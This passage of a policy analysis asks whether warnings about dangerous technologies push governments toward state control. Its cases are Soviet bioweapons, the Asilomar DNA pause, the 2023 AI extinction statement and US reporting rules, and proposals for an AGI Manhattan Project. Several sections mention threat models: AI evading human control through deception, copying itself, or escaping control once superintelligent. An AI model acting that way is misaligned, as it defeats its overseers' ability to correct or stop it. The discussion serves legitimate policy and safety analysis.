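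Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical business. *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programs, estimates that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion rubles in its first 15 years, which was modest by the standards of nuclear weapons. The defense ministry's own facilities probably employed another 15,000 people. Nearly 50 institutes and factories took part under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, and foreign governments learned the full extent only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. Boris Yeltsin later confirmed the program's existence, though Russia still officially denies it, according to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012).

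A history by Leitenberg and Zilinskas contends that Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. The US government may have encouraged that belief. In the late 1960s it ran a covert deception campaign implying that it had a secret biological program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Soviet officials who remembered this had some reason to doubt Nixon's announcement.

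The Soviet government's decades of hostility to genetics had left the field far behind the West. Soviet biologists agreed to work on weapons in exchange for much more money for their laboratories, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), which summarizes an article in *Nature*.

The Soviet program is the closest either case comes to what critics of AI warnings fear, a government that treats a dangerous technology as a strategic asset and draws civilian researchers into military work. But the Soviet state already owned the laboratories, so it had no private industry to take over. The promise of new weapons and a mistaken belief about a rival seem to have motivated it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a warning of catastrophe persuaded Soviet leaders to start the program.

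### The pause on gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, producing recombinant DNA. Nobody knew whether foreign genes might make a harmless bacterium dangerous. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning an experiment with a virus that causes tumors in animals. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, telephoned him to object, and later compared the situation to a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg postponed the part of the experiment that worried his colleagues.

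Fredrickson (1991) describes what happened next in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, in time to issue the eventual rules. At a conference in June 1973, researchers heard how easily they could now combine DNA from different sources, and those still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy gave the task to Berg, and in July 1974 his committee asked scientists worldwide to put off experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, as well as experiments involving DNA from animal viruses. The committee also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory group and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

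The appeal had no legal force, but researchers everywhere observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Time's *Doomsday* compares it with the last such attempt at self-policing, in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data so that Germany could not use it. Berg's committee published its appeal in American and British journals because it wanted every laboratory to read it. The physicists described a threat with a clear antagonist and the biologists a risk without one, in the terms that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use for warnings about AI.

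About 150 people, some 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference center in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. They disagreed sharply. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate in genetics, worried that recommendations would harden into legislation. James Watson, who had signed the appeal, now wanted the pause to end without the strict categories one working group had proposed. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter arguing that the profession could not regulate itself wisely without the public.

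On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained to the scientists how courts might hold them liable for accidents, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show they could finish what they had begun. The next day they approved a statement that most work could resume under safeguards and that some experiments should wait. Only four or five people voted against it. The new NIH advisory committee met for the first time a day later and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

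NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976. They matched each type of experiment to a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice up to sealed laboratories with airlocks and showers. They also set levels of biological containment, which for some experiments meant using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

### Why a health agency kept the job

The scientists had named NIH as the agency they wanted in charge. They already depended on its committees to judge their grant applications, and it paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money. The scientists therefore needed to persuade only other researchers, who had to stop their own experiments, and the officials who funded them.

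Other authorities tried to step in. On the day NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a televised meeting on a total ban that would have covered Harvard and MIT, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry* (2015). Members of Congress drafted bills, but none became law. Private companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, as Imperiale and Casadevall note. NIH began to relax them substantially at the end of 1978, as experience suggested the dangers were smaller than feared.

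The guidelines gave NIH, a federal agency, a say over which experiments could go ahead. This was ordinary regulation rather than soft nationalization, because NIH applied the same published rules to everyone it funded and researchers still chose their own subjects.

Rivalry with another state played almost no part in the American decision, partly because the organizers kept it out. David Baltimore, who opened the conference, called gene splicing "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to address that question. A working group had asked for an international treaty against military uses. Berg replaced the group's request with a vaguer sentence about experiments that nobody should do with the containment then available. According to Cobb, an official from the US arms control agency told Baltimore soon afterwards that the 1972 convention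 already covered new biological weapons.

By then the Soviet Union had begun a weapons program based on recombinant DNA. Fredrickson's list of participants includes five Soviet scientists, and South Seattle Emerald reports that some of the delegates concealed their links to the weapons work. If American officials had known about the program in 1975, they might well have asked whether a health agency should oversee gene splicing. Because they did not know, the case is less reassuring than it first appears.

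### A warning that gave someone the idea

Another argument for discretion about weapons is that potential attackers also learn from public warnings what is possible. The best-known example is a message about chemical and biological weapons that Ayman al-Zawahiri, a leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the group's military chief, on April 15, 1999. Al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them", through its frequent warnings about how easy they were to make. A *Wall Street Journal* reporter later found the message on a computer he had bought in Kabul. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa'ida's Anthrax Program* prints the text.

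Al-Zawahiri's remark did not name a country, though people often cite it as being about American warnings. Peter Bergen, in an extract reproduced by 911plus, says "the enemy" means the West. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that al-Zawahiri may have been thinking of US defense secretary William Cohen's television appearance in November 1997, when Cohen held up a bag of sugar to illustrate an anthrax attack on Washington. George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead dated al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to a Japanese cult's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

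Al-Qaeda started a small program the month after the message, with a budget of a few thousand dollars, and never produced a usable weapon. The message is good evidence that a warning can draw people's attention to a capability they had overlooked, but not that governments learn about weapons in the same way. Governments have their own scientists and intelligence services, and the Soviet Union had been working on germ warfare for decades before 1969.

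### What separated these cases from the bomb

| Case | Expected military advantage | Rival that officials had in mind | Civilian regulator | What the state did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, United States | Very large, once the British had shown it was feasible | Germany | None | Built and owned the industry |
| Biological weapons, United States | Small for a country with nuclear weapons | Soviet Union | None; the program belonged to the state | Gave the weapons up |
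| Biological weapons, Soviet Union | Large enough to justify a new program | United States | None independent of the state | Expanded in secret |
| Gene splicing, United States | Not considered at Asilomar | None | NIH | Issued safety rules |

Having a rival was evidently not enough to make a government want a weapon. The United States faced the Soviet Union in 1969 just as it had in 1946, yet it gave up biological weapons and kept its nuclear weapons. The two superpowers had access to much the same biology and signed the same treaty, but disagreed about how much biological weapons would add to their power. Expected military advantage therefore looks like the most important of the three differences, although four cases are too few to be sure.

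The effect of an existing regulator is harder to judge. NIH was an obvious place for officials to send the problem before anyone proposed a military one. Cobb notes that American military interest in recombinant DNA later grew, but NIH kept its guidelines for laboratories. The case doesn't show whether NIH would have kept control if the armed forces had badly wanted the technology in 1975.

NIH could enforce its rules without a new law because it was paying for the work, and few people yet had a commercial stake in the results. Stanford and the University of California had applied for a patent on the technique, but an organizer of Asilomar who knew of the application kept quiet about it. The patent eventually earned the universities and the inventors about $255 million. Frontier AI companies do not depend on government grants, so a civilian agency that wanted similar control over them would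 need legal powers that NIH did not need.

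## The 2023 extinction statement and the US reporting rules

On May 30, 2023, the heads of the leading AI companies joined academic scientists in warning that their own technology might cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the warning as a 22-word sentence. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

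### A warning on behalf of humanity

In the New York Times report *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. Yann LeCun, who won the award with them and led AI research at Meta, did not sign. The list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes professors at Chinese universities, a Russian research chief and US Congressman Ted Lieu.

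The signatories did not ask for any particular measure. Two months earlier, more than 1,000 people had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the largest models, but few of them worked at the leading companies. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he had avoided a long list of interventions because it would dilute the message. He told ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public deserved to know what was at stake. According to *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the release, the organizers also hoped to bring extinction risk "further into the overton window", the range of ideas that people will discuss seriously.

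Some signatories had already made their own proposals. Altman supported government licenses for makers of the most advanced models. The week before the statement, he and two colleagues had proposed an international agency modeled on the one that monitors nuclear energy. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks called for global action and compared the moment to the discussions nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb was built. None of these proposals would have given a government the technology for its own use.

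Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as threat-based macrosecuritization, because it presents AI as a danger to humanity's existence and ranks it with nuclear war. Humanity is plainly the referent object, but the "threat-based" label fits less well, because by their own criteria a threat has a clear antagonist and the statement does not name one. The Copenhagen School's theory also requires a demand for extraordinary measures, which the statement does not make. It is therefore an incomplete securitizing move, and governments could decide what making AI a priority meant.

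### From promises to compulsory reports

The US government was already discussing regulation with AI companies. Earlier in May, President Biden and Vice President Harris had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and Altman had then told a Senate subcommittee that the risks justified government intervention. In July, seven companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Biden's executive order of October 30 turned those commitments into policy, according to Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023).

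British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak responded in the week after the statement by announcing an international summit on AI safety, which met at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration there acknowledging that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also each created an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. The American institute chose Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50%.

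Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applied its reporting rules to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to "security, national economic security, national public health or safety". The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. The last is close to what many of the statement's signatories feared, although they had warned of a danger to humanity and the order described a danger to the nation.

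Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they protected them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until the department set its own standard, these results had to include any tests of whether a model could assist with biological weapons or copy itself.

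The order set temporary thresholds, measured in basic arithmetic operations. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report its location and capacity. Such a cluster, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the general training threshold in about 12 days.

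In a separate part of the order, Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who used their computers to train large models. He relied on emergency powers for this, citing a national emergency over cyberattacks that President Obama had declared in 2015. The order therefore combined precautions against a general risk with a measure against outside adversaries. It also exempted AI in national security systems from the red-team testing guidelines it commissioned.

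### A safety rule under a defense law

Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. Three days later, the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that it had used the Act to compel reports. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser, gave a regulator's reason, saying in an interview printed by Carrier Management (2024) that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public".

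That September the Commerce Department proposed to make the reports quarterly. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The department's reasons differed from Buchanan's. It wrote that the government had to be ready to ensure that American models were "available to the defense industrial base", the companies that supply the armed forces. The government needed safety results partly to learn which models those companies could rely on. The reports would also help officials decide whether to stimulate the development of new models.

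Less than a year after Biden ordered safety reports, a government department was defending them as a way to supply the military. This is the best evidence in the episode for the critics' second premise, that the state interprets warnings about a shared hazard as a sign that the technology is a strategic asset.

The law probably explains much of the change. The Defense Production Act lets the president gather information to assess whether industry can support national defense, so officials who used it had to connect their questions to defense. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argues that even this connection was too weak. She says the Act exists to secure the supply of goods in a crisis, and Biden was using it to regulate a speculative future danger. She calls the order a "problematic precedent", though she thinks both Trump and Biden had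 stretched the Act before. Trump had used it to order meat-processing plants to stay open during the pandemic, and Biden had used it to speed up production of baby formula.

A warning can therefore lead to a program that is legally classed as defense without anyone in government changing their mind about the danger. The reports were fairly ordinary, but the legal authority used to require them was unusual. If Congress had passed a law on AI safety, the Commerce Department could have collected the same test results without mentioning military suppliers.

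### What the statement added

The clause on evading human control and Christiano's appointment suggest that Biden and his advisers, whose agreement the order required, accepted at least part of the warning. It is much harder to show that the statement itself persuaded them, because Biden had met three of its most prominent signatories before they signed, and the company heads had been giving officials the same message in person.

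An executive order on AI would probably have followed even if Hendrycks had never published the extinction statement. Officials also had reasons to act that were unrelated to extinction, and Biden's order covered fraud, discrimination, job losses and privacy at length. The wider campaign of warnings, which included the statement, probably influenced the section on frontier models. Officials would have had little reason to ask whether models could deceive their makers or copy themselves if no one had argued that they might one day do so.

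The statement may have had a larger effect in Britain, where Sunak announced his summit within days. But he had also met the heads of the same three companies in May. The summit led to a declaration and a testing institute, close to what many of the statement's signatories wanted.

### Scientists and security officials describe different dangers

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tried to measure how Americans with authority talk about AI. They chose 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical groups, CNN and the New York Times, and marked passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "regulation" and "adversary". They took the first codes from securitization theory and added others after an initial reading. They applied "security" most often, 1,367 times, followed by "risk", 1,135 times. They applied "militarization" 575 times and "regulation" 457 times.

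Their clearest contrast is between Biden's order and a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise it and the president.

| Share of all codings in the document | Executive order (2023) | Security commission (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

Regulation codings outnumber militarization codings by about thirteen to one in the order. In the commission's report, which mentions China 696 times, militarization leads by about three to one. A Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security emphasizes militarization even more, at 43.7% of its codings.

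Scientific and technical groups mostly spoke for humanity and described a danger to everyone, while security bodies described rivals. In statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked governments to work together on managing a risk that might be existential. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found exceptions, such as the 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", which casts the United States as defender of the free world against China. They offer two explanations for the differences among government texts. Agencies may frame AI according to their mandates, or the framing may follow the president, since most of the threat-based documents date from Trump's first term. They consider the evidence for the second explanation inconclusive.

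Their counts of which codes occurred together bear even more directly on the critics' argument. "Catastrophic" occurred with "regulation" 19 times and never with "militarization", while "adversary" occurred with "regulation" once and with "militarization" 18 times. If talk of catastrophe led directly to talk of military use, one would expect at least some passages to contain both.

The sample is too small to support strong conclusions, however. The researchers selected government documents because they discussed AI in connection with national security or risk, so the figures can't show how often officials think about AI that way. Some of the contrast also comes from the type of document. An executive order that tells agencies to write rules will contain a lot about regulation, whatever its author fears, and a defense commission will discuss defense. Above all, the codings show how people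 framed AI, not what their words led anyone to do. If an official read a scientist's warning about humanity and then wrote a memo about China, the two texts would appear only as different framings.

The dates help a little with this problem. The study dates the commission's text to November 2019, three and a half years before the extinction statement. Trump had signed an order in February 2019 with a section on protecting the American advantage in AI. Officials were therefore treating AI as a strategic asset well before the company heads signed the statement. Their stated reason was competition with China.

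The commission's 696 references to China suggest that it had a sufficient motive of its own. Earlier warnings might still have alerted the security establishment to AI's power. The dates allow for this, because people had been warning about AI on humanity's behalf since about 2014, the starting point of Nathan Sears's study of the subject.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recommend risk-based framing because it takes the danger seriously without naming an enemy or declaring a permanent emergency, which leaves more room for international agreement. They admit that it also creates a diffuse, unending insecurity that can lead people to accept constant monitoring. They would like AI to eventually become a matter for conventional politics.

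Biden's order is a fair test of this advice because it is their main example of risk-based framing. The Commerce Department needed a defense justification, which replaced that framing, and the order was revoked after the next election.

### Revocation and new names

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 rescinded measures. Three days later, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and to suspend or rescind whatever hindered that goal.

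At least in early 2025, the administration loosened state control of AI while speaking openly of AI as a source of national power. It gave up a means of seeing what the companies were doing because it thought they would advance faster that way. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the critics' argument.

The two safety institutes continued under new names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and ministers said it would concentrate on dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. That June the Commerce Department renamed the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British name fits the idea that governments recast AI safety as a security matter, but the American name suggests help for industry at least as much as security.

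Neither institute gained the power to stop a model's release. The American center evaluates models by voluntary agreement, and The Cairo Review reports that xAI, Google and Microsoft joined OpenAI and Anthropic as its partners in 2026. The Commerce Department published a page about the new partners and took it down shortly afterwards.

### Whether the reporting rules set a precedent

The extinction statement was followed by visibility, the lowest stage of state control, and reporting was compulsory for less than 15 months. Biden's order did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model or give the government a right to use one. One reply is that taking a first step matters more than how large it is. If the order made exceptional state visibility normal, as The Cairo Review argues, later officials could ask for more without defending the principle again.

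Some safety researchers did ask for more while the order was in force. In July 2024, Wasil and colleagues proposed regular government interviews with AI company employees, auditors stationed inside the companies like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, and an emergency response unit that would alert national security advisers to a crisis. One of the emergencies they described was an AI system escaping human control, which they presented to the government as a threat to national security. People who worry about humanity sometimes frame the danger this way themselves, presumably because officials have the staff and legal powers to deal with national security. Still, inspecting companies for dangerous AI behavior gives the government much less control than directing their research would.

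The reporting rule was a weak legal precedent. It rested on a 2023 executive order, which the next president could cancel on his own. The order also used the Defense Production Act only to collect information. It did not settle whether the government could use the Act to compel a company to supply its product, which was the question when the defense secretary threatened Anthropic with the Act in 2026.

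Biden's order may have remained a model for later policy after Trump revoked it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's executive order of June 2026 resemble those in Biden's. The new order asked companies for early access to their models but ruled out licensing. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) interpreted this as an attempt to gain visibility without an approval process. The Trump administration had thus returned to Biden's aim, but through voluntary measures. Models had become far more capable in the intervening year and a half, which could explain the return even if Biden's order had no influence.

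## Calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI, 2024–2025

While Biden's reporting rules were still in force, a few people in San Francisco and Washington began to argue for much deeper government involvement. They wanted, or at least expected, a national project to beat China to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people at every intellectual task. People in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI. It reached a wider audience in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay "Situational Awareness".

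### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Aschenbrenner (2024) expected AGI within a few years and superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, soon afterwards. In *The Project*, a chapter of "Situational Awareness", he predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

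Aschenbrenner didn't think the government had to own any part of the AGI project. He compared the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, and suggested a joint venture between the state, the AI companies and the cloud providers. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls the plan "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history". That description is too strong, because the plan would integrate the companies' operations with the government's on an enormous scale but probably leave the companies in private hands.

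In Aschenbrenner's account, the government takes control mainly in response to the technology itself, and warnings play only a small part. He recalled that almost nobody took COVID-19 seriously in the early weeks of the pandemic, and that Congress then appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks. He expected the response to AI to follow the same course. Officials would watch AI companies' revenues soar and software take over office work. Then something would frighten them, perhaps a model that helped a novice make a biological weapon, or proof that Chinese spies had infiltrated the companies. He also cited Szilard, whose alarm about a uranium bomb most people dismissed until experiments changed other scientists' minds.

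His case for the project rests heavily on the risk of theft. A stolen copy of the model weights would give a rival the whole system, and he thought no private company could keep them from Chinese intelligence if stealing them became its top priority. Guarding them would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff, work in secure rooms and physical protection for data centers. He considered the need for this security almost enough by itself to justify the project. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims more bluntly that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab.

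Aschenbrenner also wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China. He wrote that a lead of a few months might decide a war, and that a comfortable lead would give the country time to work on safety. If tests suggested that the next system might escape control, a government with such a lead could delay training for three months, which competing companies would find much harder. He took the danger of losing control seriously and used it as a reason for the state to step in.

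He also worried that a chief executive who commanded superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, because he expected it to be the most powerful weapon in the world, at least at first. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, but the special governance structures of AI companies, he wrote, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably meant OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

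Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim, that the project was coming whether people liked it or not, was "not normative, but descriptive". But he added that if the project was inevitable, it had better start early, so that officials had a couple of years to prepare. Anyone in Washington who believed his forecast could act on this advice.

### The Commission's recommendation

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission took up the idea. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to report to it on how trade with China affects national security. The first of the 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

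The commissioners asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to provide the money. They also asked it to direct the defense secretary to give items in the AI industry a "DX rating", the highest priority that the government can attach to an order under Title I of the Defense Production Act. Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before any others. The commissioners did not ask the government to buy the companies. Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) reports that Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told reporters that the project would have to work through contracts and that the details were up to the executive branch.

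The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission based its recommendation almost entirely on rivalry with China. The chapter behind it, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), says that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power in its favor. Its main findings on AI compare the two countries' chips, cloud computing, models and data. The commissioners judged that the United States was ahead in the first three, though China was catching up. The findings mention government-led Chinese efforts to develop advanced models but no Chinese project to build AGI, so they don't clearly show that China had entered the race the commissioners were asking Congress to start.

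Axios asked Kuiken how he had weighed the concern that humans might lose control of AGI. He granted there were "definitely risks along the way", but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese one. His colleague Randall Schriver was not worried by the government's retreat from regulation, and would have been more worried by complacency while China surged ahead.

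Kuiken also said he had persuaded the other commissioners by telling them to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for advance notice. He may well have read Aschenbrenner, and the two proposals are alike. But the argument Kuiken described requires only a fear of falling behind, not a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Commission's example closely fits the second of the four premises in the critics' argument, since its members regarded AI as a strategic asset. It offers little support for the claim that warnings about AI danger led them to that view.

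### Whether the forecast helps to fulfill itself

Gideon Futerman, an Oxford researcher who has applied Nathan Sears's work to AI, called Aschenbrenner's essay performative, meaning that it helps to create the dangerous world it predicts. If enough influential people come to believe that American survival depends on reaching superintelligence first, they will start a race even if no other country is competing. A promise to slow down later for safety then becomes hard to keep, because slowing down looks like surrender.

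Futerman supported this by counting words. Aschenbrenner used "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China. Futerman concluded that Aschenbrenner presented the United States as what needed protection and China as the threat, whereas people who speak for humanity usually present superintelligence itself as the threat. He conceded that Aschenbrenner probably believed an American victory would be good for the whole world, but thought that in practice this belief leads to the same policies as plain nationalism.

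He expected some readers to ask why an essay by a 23-year-old should matter. He answered that expert communities had already changed how governments saw dangers such as the ozone hole and nuclear winter, and that people close to the AI safety movement already held influential posts. He also cited Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb. During the missile defense debates of the 1980s, Teller helped persuade American officials of false claims about Soviet capabilities.

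The word counts show whom Aschenbrenner wanted to protect, but not whether he changed anyone's mind. The Commission's recommendation is the most obvious decision he may have influenced, but Kuiken's account doesn't establish whether he did.

Futerman also disagreed with critics who blame warnings in general. He wanted more warnings on behalf of humanity, because he thought they could lead to a pause or a single international project. He objected only to warnings that involve a foreign enemy. If he is right, people who warn that AI endangers everyone bear little responsibility for a national AGI project and may even make one less likely.

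### The Manhattan Trap

In December 2024 Futerman tried another approach with Corin Katzke, a researcher at the think tank Convergence Analysis. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions of people who want to race and argues that those assumptions imply racing is self-defeating.

Calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI began with the claim that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match gradual progress or interfere before it was complete. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so that a rival could no longer credibly threaten to strike back. AGI might not produce such a leap or overcome deterrence. A country could gain more by spreading AGI through its economy than by developing it first, so the paper is only indirectly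 relevant to the Commission's proposal.

Katzke and Futerman also assumed that governments understand the stakes and act rationally to protect their survival. A government that did not understand them would have no reason to race.

They argued that a race under these conditions would create three dangers, and that a country would have to avoid all three to win.

The first risk of an American project to build superintelligence is war. If the technology would leave China defenseless, China has good reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or limited strikes on data centers and chip factories. The United States could avoid this only if China did not grasp the project's importance, failed to notice it, or expected to win the race itself. If China did not grasp its importance, the United States would have no reason to race. Secrecy is unlikely to work for a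 project that needs so much electricity and so many chips. If China expected to win, the race would be close and neither side would have time to spare for safety. Better security also gives a rival more reason to bomb the project if it cannot steal the technology.

The project might then lose control of the system it built. Katzke and Futerman took no position on how likely this is in general, but they pointed out that losing control of a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would be catastrophic. Such a system would also have to improve extremely fast to outpace every other advanced AI, and control methods that worked on its predecessors might stop working before anyone could replace them.

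A system that stayed under control would still put immense power in the hands of a few people. Whoever could defeat the Chinese armed forces with it could also ignore Congress and the courts. In their view, an American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

People who favor racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country would do best by racing while the other holds back, so both race, although both would be better off if neither did. Katzke and Futerman replied that the dangers make even racing alone unattractive, so the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. They illustrated this with the following payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

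| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | US 10, China 10 | US 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | US 1, China 1 |

(Their own table makes sense only with the column player's payoff first. Read the usual way round, it would make restraint the better choice whatever the other side did, and there would be no dilemma.)

Let *p* be the probability that American leaders assign to China holding back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, which is why Katzke and Futerman thought that inspections could keep the peace even if they were far from perfect. But the result depends on the 2 in the bottom left corner, the value to the United States of winning alone. If American leaders thought that was worth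 12, they would race even if they were certain China would hold back, and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

The assumption of decisive advantage is easy to attack. Abiri (2025) notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. But test scores are a poor guide to military power, and a close contest now does not rule out a sudden leap later. In any case, Katzke and Futerman borrowed this assumption from their opponents, who lose their main reason to race if a lead in AI never lasts.

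The weakest part of the paper's argument is its claim that each country could tell whether the other was building superintelligence. One of its examples shows why this matters. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider a Chinese victory just as bad as losing control, they will go ahead. Restraint would be the safer choice only if inspections reduced the chance of China building one to below 10%.

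Katzke and Futerman thought inspectors could police a treaty on superintelligence, because a superintelligence project would need the very largest data centers and no country's economy would depend on it yet. But private companies build such data centers to train commercial models. An inspector outside could see the chips and the electricity use but couldn't tell whether a company was training its next product or a superintelligence, and the company itself might not know. Katzke and Futerman accepted that the military and civilian uses of general-purpose AI are nearly impossible to tell apart, and that better algorithms or training spread over many sites would make a treaty harder to police. Two governments could avoid having to tell these projects apart by limiting every very large training run, but this would also restrict products that people already use.

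Officials also show little sign of seeing the payoffs this way. When Kuiken said he would rather the United States had AGI than China, he did not mention the possibility that neither would build it.

### Deterrence instead of a race

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expected countries to sabotage each other's projects, but hoped to make use of the sabotage. Dan Hendrycks had organized the extinction statement of 2023, Eric Schmidt had run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed Scale AI, a company that had recently won a major defense contract. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed itself.

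The reasoning is that a country that builds a superintelligence will either lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps gain what Hendrycks calls a strategic monopoly on power. Other countries have reason to prevent both outcomes, so they would threaten to disable any project that came close, and this threat would deter every country from trying. The rest of the strategy is to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to stay economically and militarily competitive.

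*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the case for deterrence, rejects an American crash program, calling an "AI Manhattan Project" ill-advised. Hendrycks told Lawfare that racing ahead was not a robust plan, because nobody could assume that one country would have a substantial lead.

Less than two years after releasing a warning on humanity's behalf, Hendrycks held that superintelligence was inescapably a matter of national security, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* in the AI Safety Newsletter, which his own center publishes. Hendrycks himself, rather than an official, had turned a warning about a shared hazard into one about rival states. He used the language of national security to oppose a national project, so such language does not always come with a demand for state control of development. But his plan still requires intelligence agencies to watch foreign data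 centers and be ready to attack them.

### Leicht's case against inevitability

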